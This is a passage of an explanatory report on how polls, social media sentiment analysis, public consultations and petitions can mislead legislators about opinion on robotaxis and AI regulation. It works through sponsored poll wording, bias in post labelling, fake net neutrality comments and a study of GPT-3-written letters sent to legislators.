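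The poll also gave respondents information from only one side. A robotaxi company could have paid for a poll with the same design and told respondents about the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's July 2026 finding that Waymo's vehicles crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Its "after" figures would probably have moved the other way. Neither poll would measure what voters think after hearing both sides, or whether the effect lasts a week.

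ABATE's headline was that residents demanded reforms "before embracing" driverless taxis, but the second question asked for people's views after they had heard about the reforms, not the views they would hold if the reforms were law. The survey had no question on whether a state driving test would make driverless taxis acceptable, which is what matters most for ABATE's own bills. The poll also did little to advance those bills. The House sent its version back to the Rules Committee in March, and the Senate returned the companion bill to its Assignments Committee in April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4789* and *SB3308* pages.

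The sample also overrepresents Madison and St. Clair counties, which supplied 52% of respondents but have less than a tenth of the area's residents. ABATE's description of the method doesn't mention weighting. The stated margin of error, 4.37 points, is the margin for a simple random sample of 503 people (98/√503), so it includes no design effect.

The tables from the Teamsters' poll are more informative than the union's announcement. Teamsters (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of Illinois voters opposed allowing any driverless cars or trucks, and that 78% opposed driverless heavy trucks. The sample size, dates and percentages match those in *IL Statewide Autonomous Car*, whose tables show that the pollster tested two wordings, asking half the sample about "driverless vehicles" and the other half about "fully autonomous vehicles".

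| Allow on Illinois roads? | "Driverless" | "Fully autonomous" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: favour | 29% | 35% | 32% |
| Vehicles: oppose | 64% | 54% | 59% |
| Heavy trucks: favour | 19% | 25% | 22% |
| Heavy trucks: oppose | 78% | 69% | 73% |

The union publicised both figures from the "driverless" half, which showed more opposition. Its press release described them as opposition to "autonomous vehicles", although only 54% were opposed when the question used that term. With about 300 voters in each half, chance could produce a gap of about eight points, or nearly ten with a design effect of 1.5. The ten-point gap on vehicles is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

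Most of that gap came from Democrats, 69% of whom opposed "driverless" vehicles and 51% "fully autonomous" ones. Among Republicans the figures were 57% and 58%. The wording therefore changed which party's voters appeared more opposed, and a legislator who saw only one half of the poll would be misled. "Driverless" may make Democrats think of drivers losing their jobs, but that is a guess. The tables also cover dozens of subgroups, so some large gaps will be due to chance.

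More Illinois voters opposed the vehicles than favoured them in both polls and under both wordings. That finding is credible because YouGov, with no campaign group behind the question, also found a 20-point lead for opponents of local driverless taxis among American adults. The size of the Illinois majority depends too much on the wording to be used as evidence.

### What other sponsors asked in 2026

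SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, produced the poll of three Texas cities that found broad support for crash reporting. The group's poll questions follow its policy goals. *Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere*, its launch announcement, set out those goals and then gave the results of a national poll on them: 88% wanted companies to report all crashes, 70% wanted manufacturers to be liable when their systems cause one, and 68% wanted vehicles to carry both cameras and lidar, a laser sensor. In Texas, according to FOX 4, between 60% and 73% said that Tesla should lose its permission to run robotaxis until it shows that they are safe. SAVE-US says that the service had at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. FOX 4 didn't report whether respondents heard that number before they answered, which would make a great difference to the result.

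Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), a group that lobbies Congress for stricter vehicle standards, commissioned a national poll of 2,023 adults in March. It found that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 85% about driverless trucks. But nearly as many, 83%, were concerned about large trucks in general. People readily say they are concerned when a pollster asks about a hazard. The difference was larger for the stronger response, with 54% "very concerned" about driverless trucks and 39% about large trucks in general.

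Advocates also reported its results in a way that made support look higher. Support for a "vision test" for driverless cars was 76%, which rose to 92% "among those with a stated position" because that figure leaves out the roughly 17% of respondents who took no side. The reform was popular on either measure, since only around 7% of the full sample opposed it, but the 92% figure could give readers the impression that nearly everyone had taken a side.

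When opinion is closely divided, leaving out undecided respondents can create a majority. The pollster OpinionWay surveyed 8,418 adults in nine capitals in November 2025 for Clean Cities, a European network that promotes public transport, cycling and electric vehicles. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports that 37% supported the arrival of autonomous vehicles, 35% opposed it and 28% were undecided. Without the undecided, support would be 51%. Clean Cities rightly put the ambivalence in its headline, but its campaign director, Barbara Stoll, went further than the results when she said that the public would back mayors who make robotaxis complement public transport. The poll found 83% support for better public transport, but the published results include no question about rules for robotaxis.

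| Sponsor | Where | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | Illinois | Allowing driverless vehicles on the state's roads | 64% oppose |
| ABATE | Four areas of Illinois | View of driverless taxis sharing the road | 50% unfavourable |
| SAVE-US (as reported by FOX 4) | Three Texas cities | Whether the vehicles are safe | 22% to 36% say yes |
| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | United States | Concern about sharing the road with driverless cars | 81% concerned |
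| Clean Cities | Nine European capitals | Support for the arrival of autonomous vehicles | 35% oppose |

The Advocates poll measured worry, and some of the worried would still allow the vehicles, so the table's 81% for America and 35% for Europe can't be compared as levels of opposition. Sponsors also don't always get the answer that suits their business. Tennant and colleagues found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in 13 of the 17 commercial surveys they could judge, although the sponsors included carmakers and technology firms. They point out that a blunt question about comfort gives newspapers a clear story, which may be all a sponsor wants.

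### Distrust, permission and safeguards

Many people who distrust driverless vehicles would not ban them. The research firm Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 8,000 American voters in May 2025, and Sherwood News (2025) reported that 71% would not ride in a robotaxi while 43% thought robotaxis should be illegal. At least 28% therefore would not ride in one but did not say they should be illegal. In the Advocates poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The question did not specify those requirements, so the figure shows openness to regulation in principle, not approval of any particular standard.

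Most people may support a safeguard whether a majority wants a ban or very few do. Suppose 30% of voters want to ban driverless vehicles, 50% would allow those that have passed an independent test, and 20% would allow them now. A pollster asks whether to allow driverless vehicles and doesn't mention a test. If the middle group assumes today's rules would apply, 80% are opposed. If it assumes regulators will test the vehicles first, 70% are in favour. A question about requiring the test would get at least 80% support in either case, because people who want a ban have no reason to object to a test. To find out how many people hold each position, a pollster has to offer all three in one question.

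The choice of verb can also change a poll's result. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% would "forbid" them. People seem to find it easier to withhold permission than to impose a ban, although the legal effect is the same. The question in the Teamsters' poll was about allowing the vehicles, while the one in the 2025 national survey was about making robotaxis illegal. This difference in wording may explain part of the gap between 59% and 43%.

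Support for safeguards is also high because the questions seldom mention their drawbacks. In an earlier poll, reported in ITS Digest's *Americans Concerned About Sharing Roadways with Driverless Cars*, Advocates described the vision test as a check that a car can correctly identify everyone around it, including cyclists and people who use assistive devices, which gives respondents little reason to object. But 76% support for the idea doesn't help a legislator decide how many missed pedestrians make a vehicle fail, who runs the test or how long companies must wait for it.

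Such results also don't show which safeguard matters most. In the 2026 Advocates poll, support for four federal requirements on driverless vehicles ranged from 74% to 79%, too narrow a spread to rank them. Support for ABATE's four reforms varied more. Between 66% and 73% supported the three that concerned testing or removing unsafe vehicles, but only 58% wanted cities to be able to regulate and restrict driverless taxis, and 34% were against it. That question probably divided people because it involved a conflict over who should be in charge. It also combined two powers, and someone might want cities to set pick-up zones but not to keep the vehicles out. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) advises people designing surveys on automated shuttles to ask about one item per question.

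A pollster who wants to measure priority has to make people give something up. The pollster could ask whether they would still want the test if it delayed the service by two years or added a dollar to each fare, or have them pick one safeguard out of four. The whole subject may still rank low against other issues. When RABA Research asked Texans in 2023 to choose the state's highest priority from a list that didn't include driverless vehicles, 24% chose healthcare and 4% chose fixing the roads.

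### Opposed majorities on California's AI bill

Question wording changes a poll's result more when hardly anyone has read the bill. In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians in July and found 59% in support and 20% opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill, found 28% in support and 46% opposed in its own poll.

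The institute told respondents that the bill would make companies "conduct safety tests" and would make them liable if their models caused "catastrophic harm" and they had not taken appropriate precautions, but it didn't mention any cost. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but it didn't mention the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The Chamber's version was more misleading, because the bill's main duties applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, which few small startups can afford. But the institute's question was hardly neutral either. Most respondents had probably learned nearly everything they knew about SB 1047 from the description they had just heard, so each poll mainly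 measured reactions to its own wording.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Neither poll had included a question about that. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

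### A question about something else

When no survey has asked the question researchers need, they sometimes use the closest one available. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) studied chatbots that advise travellers and software that generates artificial crash records. For public attitudes, they used Pew Research Center's August 2024 survey of 4,538 adults. They relied most on a question about the effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years.

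Rafe and Das acknowledge that the Pew question doesn't measure whether people accept generative AI in transport, but they still use the answers in a risk index, which they calculate for each combination of chatbot and topic. The index also includes measures of how unevenly the chatbot advises different groups and how realistic the artificial crash records are. The Pew question mentions neither chatbots nor roads, so it can't show whether people would mind a chatbot's advice on driving in snow more than its explanation of a congestion charge. Someone might expect AI to damage the country by destroying jobs and still welcome good advice from a chatbot about an icy road. A regulator who saw only the index couldn't tell that its attitude component came from a question about AI in general.

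Legislators do not need to make the same substitution for robotaxis by relying on the many polls about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* (2026) reports attitudes to driverless cars specifically. It found that 7% of adults would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable. The question did not cover whether driverless cars should be allowed.

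## What social media posts can and cannot show about public opinion

People on social media write about driverless cars in their own words, without a pollster choosing the question. Researchers usually turn the posts into percentages with sentiment analysis, in which software labels each post positive, negative or neutral towards a subject. They still have to decide which posts to collect, which to discard, how to label the rest and what to count. Those decisions can change the result as much as the wording of a poll question can.

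### Collecting and cleaning the posts

Researchers begin by choosing search terms. A narrow term such as "robotaxi" misses a cyclist's complaint about "that thing with the spinning sensor", while "Tesla" brings in stock tips and complaints about door handles. The choice between "driverless" and "autonomous", which made a ten-point difference in the Teamsters' poll, also affects whose posts a search finds. *Data Mining Twitter to Improve Automated Vehicle Safety* needed a custom machine-learning search to find relevant tweets.

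Even elaborate filters let through a lot of irrelevant material. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what Americans expect AI to do to the economy in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* They used a language model to choose 288 relevant Reddit forums and extracted 122,191 quotations from about 5.5 million posts and comments. About 27% of the quotations were off topic because they concerned only AI or only the economy.

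The results also depend on which posts researchers collect. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, collected 433 replies to Cruise's own posts on X between the crash and June 2024. They classed 59% as positive and 21% as negative, a surprisingly favourable response given the circumstances. People who follow a robotaxi company's announcements are probably keener on robotaxis than the average San Francisco resident.

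Cleaning a collection of social media posts can remove most of them. Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, gathered 6.77 million English tweets about automated vehicles from 2012 to 2021. They removed duplicates, bots and tweets with links, and kept only tweets with at least one emotional word, which left 509,069. Of these, 41% were negative, 33% positive and 27% neutral. As Sauvayre and colleagues acknowledge, the 41% is a share of emotional tweets only, so it is a poor guide to everything people wrote on the subject.

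Researchers have no obviously right way to treat reposts. The most popular tweet in that collection had 8,286 retweets. Counting them all gives one person's remark more weight than thousands of others, but dropping them excludes thousands of people who may have agreed with it. The choice can affect a large part of the data. In *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), removing reposts reduced the dataset from 129,543 posts across six platforms to 112,698. In *Using LLMs to Infer Non-Binary COVID-19 Sentiments of Chinese Micro-bloggers* (2025), duplicates made up 43% of about four million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X.

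Bots, which are accounts run by software, are harder to remove. A team at Indiana University and the University of Southern California estimated in 2017 that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Detection programs look for signs such as constant posting and repetitive text, so they remove some people who post a lot and miss bots that behave like people. Language models have made it easier for bots to imitate people, both on social media and in online surveys. Legislators can ask researchers for their totals with and without the suspected bots, and shouldn't rely on a conclusion that depends on which total is used.

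### Labelling tone and target

The simplest labelling programs count words from a list of positive and negative terms. Such a program would probably label "Great, another robotaxi blocking a fire engine" as positive. Testa and colleagues used a word list to label the replies to Cruise, many of which called for honesty, transparency and safety. Those words count as positive even in an angry post, so the method may have added to the 59%.

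Other programs learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. In *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), nine people labelled Weibo posts about Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. A program trained on 2,697 of these posts was 59% accurate. Labelling every post positive would have been correct for 40% of the hand-labelled posts. The program that Sauvayre and colleagues trained was 69% accurate.

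Large language models do better still. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments*, found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human experts on about 80% of posts about heated tobacco. The Weibo study of COVID-19, which used the small model Llama 3 8B, still had problems with sarcasm and concluded that detecting it on a larger scale would require better accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, so current models probably make fewer mistakes.

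A program can also correctly label a post as negative but misidentify what it is criticising. Some people who replied to Cruise preferred its competitor Waymo, and others wanted Cruise to expand once it had new leaders. They were hostile to the company but supported the technology. On Weibo, some users complained that Apollo Go's service was less autonomous than they wanted because its cars had safety operators on board. A count of negative posts would group these users with people who want the cars off the road. Stance detection, which labels a post as for or against a named target, is better suited to policy questions if researchers name the right target. For a decision on Cruise's permit, the target is Cruise, but for a state law, it is driverless vehicles in general.

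### Why a larger sample doesn't cancel labelling errors

Sauvayre and colleagues suggest that with half a million tweets, wrong labels may amount to mere noise. That is true only if mistakes in one direction balance mistakes in the other. In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 posts are negative. The program catches 80% of these (160 posts) but also wrongly flags 30% of the others (240 posts), so it counts 400 negative posts, twice the true number.

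| | Flagged as negative | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Positive or neutral | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| **Total** | **400** | **600** | **1,000** |

The program labelled 72% of the posts correctly, but it reports that 40% are negative when the true share is 20%. It would still report 40% if it analysed a million posts.

Researchers can correct the total if they know how often the program errs. Its sensitivity is the share of truly negative posts that it catches (here 0.8), and its specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves unflagged (here 0.7). Then:

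true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that gives (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%.

When the program is mediocre, a small error in its estimated specificity can change the corrected result a lot. If specificity were 75% instead of 70%, the same observed share of 40% would imply a true share of 27%, and at 65% it would imply 11%. Researchers estimate specificity from posts they have labelled by hand. With 200 such posts that aren't negative, the margin of error is about six points, so chance alone could produce an error of five points in either direction. The Weibo study of COVID-19 checked its program against 199 posts in all, which another language model had labelled first and a native speaker had then verified.

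Trends are more reliable than levels, as long as the error rates stay the same. If the true share in the example rose from 20% to 30%, the program would report a rise from 40% to 45%, which is too small but in the right direction. But the error rates may well change after a crash. A program may label a tweet that only reports a death as negative because it contains words such as "killed", whatever its author thinks of the technology. Kim and Kim also warn that unequal accuracy across the categories can distort the overall results.

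### Heavy posters and everyone else

Even if every post were labeled correctly, the labels would describe posts rather than people, and a small share of users writes most posts. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by US users. A later Pew analysis found that the most active 25% wrote 97% of these users' tweets in the summer of 2021.

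Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of heavy posters and 30% of other users are hostile to robotaxis. Suppose also that hostile users write only hostile posts, and that within each group they post as often as friendlier users.

- Share of posts that are hostile: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%
- Share of users who are hostile: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%

A researcher who counted posts would conclude that most of the platform's users are hostile, when about a third are. The size of this distortion depends on how much frequent and infrequent tweeters differ. Pew's 2019 study found only modest differences between them in many attitudes, so on many subjects the distortion will be smaller than this. Researchers can avoid it by counting each account once.

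Social media data still leave out people who never post. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) obtained 15,160 valid Twitter names from survey respondents. Only 52% of these accounts had ever sent a tweet. The researchers found tweets about vaccines from just 1,338 of the accounts between April 2020 and February 2021, during the pandemic.

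Most people don't use the platforms that researchers favour. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 adults, 84% had used YouTube and 71% Facebook, but only 26% had used Reddit and 21% X, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *YouTube and Facebook remain dominant as new Pew data shows shifts*. If 34% of X's users were hostile to robotaxis and we knew nothing about the other 79% of adults, the share of all adults who were hostile could be anywhere from 7% to 86%.

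Social media users differ from the population in ways that probably affect their views of robotaxis. Men are more likely than women, and younger people more likely than older people, to say they get news from X and Reddit, according to the Pew figures in HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*. *Attention and attitudes of Chinese social media users towards autonomous vehicles* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 616,355 Weibo posts, found that among individual users, men and people aged 18 to 30 showed the most interest in automated vehicles. Pollsters can weight a sample that has too many young men, but researchers who study posts seldom know the users' age or sex.

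A city or state can also have trouble telling where posts come from. Researchers often have to guess X users' locations from their posts, while Weibo displays the province. Wang and colleagues could therefore see that Hubei, whose capital, Wuhan, had Apollo Go's cars on its streets, produced the most posts in the first half of 2024. When the service became a national topic in July, Guangdong produced more than twice as many posts as Hubei. An official in Wuhan who relied on the national total would mainly have learned what people elsewhere thought about the service in Wuhan.

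### Twitter and the crashes of March 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a human safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later a driver died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, a level 2 system. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) compared over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The American Automobile Association (AAA) happened to survey drivers before and after the crashes too, in December 2017 and April 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*).

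| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on self-driving technology that were negative | 14% | 46% | +32 points |
| Tweets on Uber that were negative | 19% | 30% | +11 points |
| Drivers too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle (AAA) | 63% | 73% | +10 points |

The tweets and the survey results moved in the same direction, but the change on Twitter was about three times as large. One likely reason is that different people were tweeting after the crashes. Self-driving cars had mostly interested enthusiasts before then, but afterwards they were all over the news. The negative share of tweets could therefore have risen a lot even if nobody had changed their mind.

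Twitter was probably more misleading before the crashes than after them. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* describes a May 2017 survey in which 54% of adults were at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles and 56% were unwilling to ride in one. A legislator who saw only that 14% of tweets were negative in early March 2018 would have thought the public was at ease. Fear rose after the crashes, but the 73% of drivers whom the AAA then found too afraid to ride was still below the 78% it had found in early 2017.

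The two studies differ on how long the effect of the Uber crash lasted. *YouTube AV 50K*, a 2018 collection of YouTube comments, showed sentiment falling sharply in March and recovering within months. Sauvayre and colleagues found that the crash began the most negative period of the decade they studied, which ran to the end of 2021. They report a 137% fall in sentiment, but the percentage is large because the starting value was close to zero. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average fell from −0.062 to −0.147, a drop of about 4% of the scale's length. The studies used different platforms and software, and one kept only emotional tweets, so comparing them can't establish whether public opinion of the technology recovered.

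Crashes don't reliably make posts more negative. *The autonomous vehicle social network* (Jefferson and McDonald, 2019) found that positive and negative sentiment both decreased after a different Tesla Autopilot crash. A small share of accounts had written most of the tweets, and other users rarely retweeted them.

### The same people on Twitter and in a survey

Comparing all tweets with all survey answers can't show whether a difference comes from who posts or from what they choose to post. Joseph and colleagues could separate the two because they had both tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 people. They read 1,372 of these people's tweets about Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, judged whether each tweet's writer was for or against the subject, and checked that judgement against the writer's survey answers.

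The readers almost never identified people who had given neutral or undecided answers. On vaccines, this group made up 44% of those surveyed, and a count of tweets would have missed almost all of them. Among the rest, around 30% of the people whose tweets looked favourable to vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in the survey. Some had changed their minds between answering the survey and tweeting, but people's survey answers were much more consistent with each other over time than with their tweets. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds, and that the left-leaning climate on Twitter may have affected what they were willing to say there.

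Humans did the labelling in this study, so better software wouldn't have closed the gap. People can complain about the effects of a policy they support. During lockdowns, many parents tweeted that they were exhausted by teaching their children at home, and many of the same parents supported the lockdown. Someone stuck behind a stalled robotaxi may likewise post a furious complaint and still think the city should allow the service. For a legislator, the absence of the middle group is probably the more serious problem. In the nine European capitals that Clean Cities polled, 28% were undecided about automated vehicles, and these are the people the terms of a rule might persuade.

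### Access to data since 2023

Much of this research would be hard to repeat. Sauvayre and colleagues collected their decade of tweets through a programme that gave academics free access to Twitter's archive. Twitter, which became X in 2023, closed the programme that year and began charging for bulk data. Reddit also began charging for large-scale access that year, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. European Union law requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers use public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this access.

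Researchers have adapted in ways that weaken their results. Some buy posts through commercial services, as the mental health study did with Brandwatch. Others study whichever platform is still open, which may not be the one used by the people a rule affects. Comparisons over long periods are affected most. A researcher comparing reactions to a robotaxi crash in 2026 with those of March 2018 has to pay for the data and allow for changes in who uses X. Outsiders also find it hard to check the results. European privacy law prevented Sauvayre and colleagues from publishing the tweets they had collected, and X's prices now discourage anyone from collecting them again.

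### What posts are good for

Speed is the best reason to use social media. Wang and colleagues counted 165 posts about Apollo Go on 7 July 2024 and 6,226 on 12 July. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by 702 to 188 on 8 July, but by only 2,429 to 2,273 four days later. The program's labels were too unreliable for exact shares, but a transport department could have seen within the week that the service had become contentious. It could also have read the posts to learn that people were worried about taxi drivers' jobs. By contrast, the AAA's survey came out two months after the Uber crash. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the same case for product safety in *Large language model enhanced public opinion monitoring for China's portable energy market*, which followed a series of incidents with portable chargers.

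Posts can also reveal complaints that no survey asked about. Liu and colleagues compared the themes they found on Reddit with 22 themes from six established reports, several of them by pollsters. They found 16 of the 22 on Reddit, along with themes missing from the reports, such as proposals for a universal basic income and the worries of Uber drivers. Online forums can include people whom pollsters struggle to find, such as long-distance truck drivers, who discuss driverless trucks on a large American truckers' forum.

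But people rarely say what the government should do unless they are asked. Only 1.3% of the Reddit quotations in that study were about this, compared with 26% in 1,058 interviews in which a chatbot asked about it. Posts are therefore more useful for describing a problem than for choosing between remedies.

*Who moves with the robotaxi?* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that posts can reveal the concerns of different road users as well as yield percentages. The study used a language model to sort over 170,000 comments on Apollo Go in Wuhan by whether the writer was speaking as a passenger, a pedestrian or a motorist. Passengers liked the rides but found the service area and access rules inconvenient. Motorists complained about unpredictable driving, congestion and lost work. Pedestrians wanted to know who was accountable and what the car was about to do. A regulator could test signals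 that show a car's next move, then survey pedestrians about them.

For some purposes, the share of negative posts doesn't matter. If a wheelchair user posts a video of a robotaxi that stopped where its ramp couldn't open, the regulator needs to find out whether the company's other cars do the same.

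## What consultations, petitions and citizens' panels add

A wheelchair user who can't board a robotaxi can post a video of the problem, but the regulator may not see it. If the regulator is consulting on robotaxi rules, she can describe the problem to the officials writing them. A consultation response takes more effort than a poll answer, and a day on a citizens' panel takes much more. People who make that effort tend to give fuller reasons, but they are not typical of the public.

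### How a consultation works

A public body may consult on a proposed rule or, at an earlier stage, on questions about something it might regulate. After the deadline, officials sort the responses by theme, publish a summary and decide what to change. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British government holds around 600 consultations a year and that some attract more than 100,000 responses. US agencies must consider the comments they receive, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Because agencies have to consider the arguments in the comments, one well-documented comment about ramps can matter as much as ten thousand copies of it.

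Few people respond to a typical consultation. The Scottish Government's eight-week consultation on licensing cosmetic procedures such as injections received responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. That is fewer than one individual for every 2,000 adults in Scotland. Respondents usually have a stake in the outcome, or somebody has asked them to respond.

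Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 30% oppose robotaxis. If 1% of the opponents respond to a consultation but only 0.1% of everyone else, the city receives 3,000 responses from opponents and 700 from other people. Opponents make up 81% of the responses. A longer consultation with more responses wouldn't bring that share closer to 30% if opponents were still ten times as likely as everyone else to respond.

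The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) likewise notes that the share of responses to a British transport consultation that mention a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view. The department encourages its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. This is an improvement, but a hurried legislator could still mistake a dominant view among respondents for the view of most voters. The sentence that reports the dominant view should also say how many people responded and who they were.

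Consultations are good at showing whom a rule would affect and how. A bus company can explain which stops are already too crowded for robotaxis to use. A fire service can describe what happens when a driverless car blocks a hydrant. The Law Commissions collected this kind of evidence before Parliament passed Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

Regulators seem to value such detail. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But it also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. This suggests that agencies often discuss a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

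Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in consultations. But the study left out 10,452 shorter comments, about 80% of which came from individuals. Its results therefore describe people who write at length, most of them probably for an organisation.

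### Campaigns and petitions

Campaign groups make it easy to respond. A supporter adds their name to a text the group has written and submits it online, so the regulator may receive 50,000 copies of one argument. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Tran and colleagues describe studies in which US agencies responded to the number of comments as well as their content, but also one that found mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

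Officials should keep copies of a campaign's template response, because each may come from a real person who cares about the subject, but report them separately from individually written responses. A sensible summary would describe the campaign's argument once, name the organiser and give the number of people who signed. Software can group identical and nearly identical texts. Officials should then read whatever people added to the template, since someone who changed a paragraph may have described an experience that nobody else reported.

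The British government handled a campaign in roughly this way in its 2025 consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for that consultation, analysts processed responses from a campaign website separately from the main ones. The task is harder when campaigners write their own questionnaires. The Independent Commission that reviewed the water industry considered surveys by two campaigns, one run by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and had to work out where their questions matched its own.

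Nobody can sign against a petition, so it can't show how many people take the opposite view. The UK Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures, or about 0.2% of British adults. Reaching that threshold shows that the organisers could find 100,000 people who cared enough to sign, but a large majority of the public could still be on either side. It also matters who signs. New York drivers who petition about robotaxis, for example, have their own income at stake.

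### Fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the state's investigators found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

| Who produced the fake comments | Number | Position |
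|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a campaign that the broadband industry funded | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry's group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Its campaign hired companies that collect contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed the people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

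According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC's leadership had already proposed repealing the rules, and the FCC did so, so the comments probably didn't change the decision. Anyone who had counted the comments would mostly have been comparing the number produced by a student's script with the number produced by the industry's contractors.

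The repeated texts were at least easy to recognise. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

Fraud is even easier when a consultation uses multiple-choice questions. In October 2023 the British government consulted on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged 76% of them fraudulent, according to University of Edinburgh research reported in a newspaper and quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). Nearly all the fraudulent responses ticked boxes against the restrictions, which a simple program can do without a language model. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the government's plans. If officials had counted every response, and all the fraudulent ones had opposed the plans, support would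 have appeared to be about 19%.

Regulators could avoid much of this by leaving such questions out. They mainly produce percentages, and even the honest percentages don't describe the public.

### Letters and comments written by software

Language models can write a different text for every name, which removes the repeated wording that was the main clue in the net neutrality case. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice machine-written letters. Students wrote letters to state legislators that took left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues. Kreps and Kriner gave these as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, and compared the reply rates.

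Kreps and Kriner report in their Brookings article that legislators replied to machine-written letters only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. On education, the machine-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though chance could explain the difference. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower.

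The experiment couldn't show whether any letter changed a legislator's view of an issue. A reply is also weak evidence that an office believed a letter, because some offices answer almost everything. But if offices had recognised the machine-written letters, they would presumably have ignored many of them, and the gap in reply rates would have been larger. Some legislators did notice mistakes, such as a "single father" called Rebecca, and others could have noticed that the letters lacked details about the district. Current models make fewer such mistakes and can easily name a local street, so the gap has probably shrunk or disappeared.

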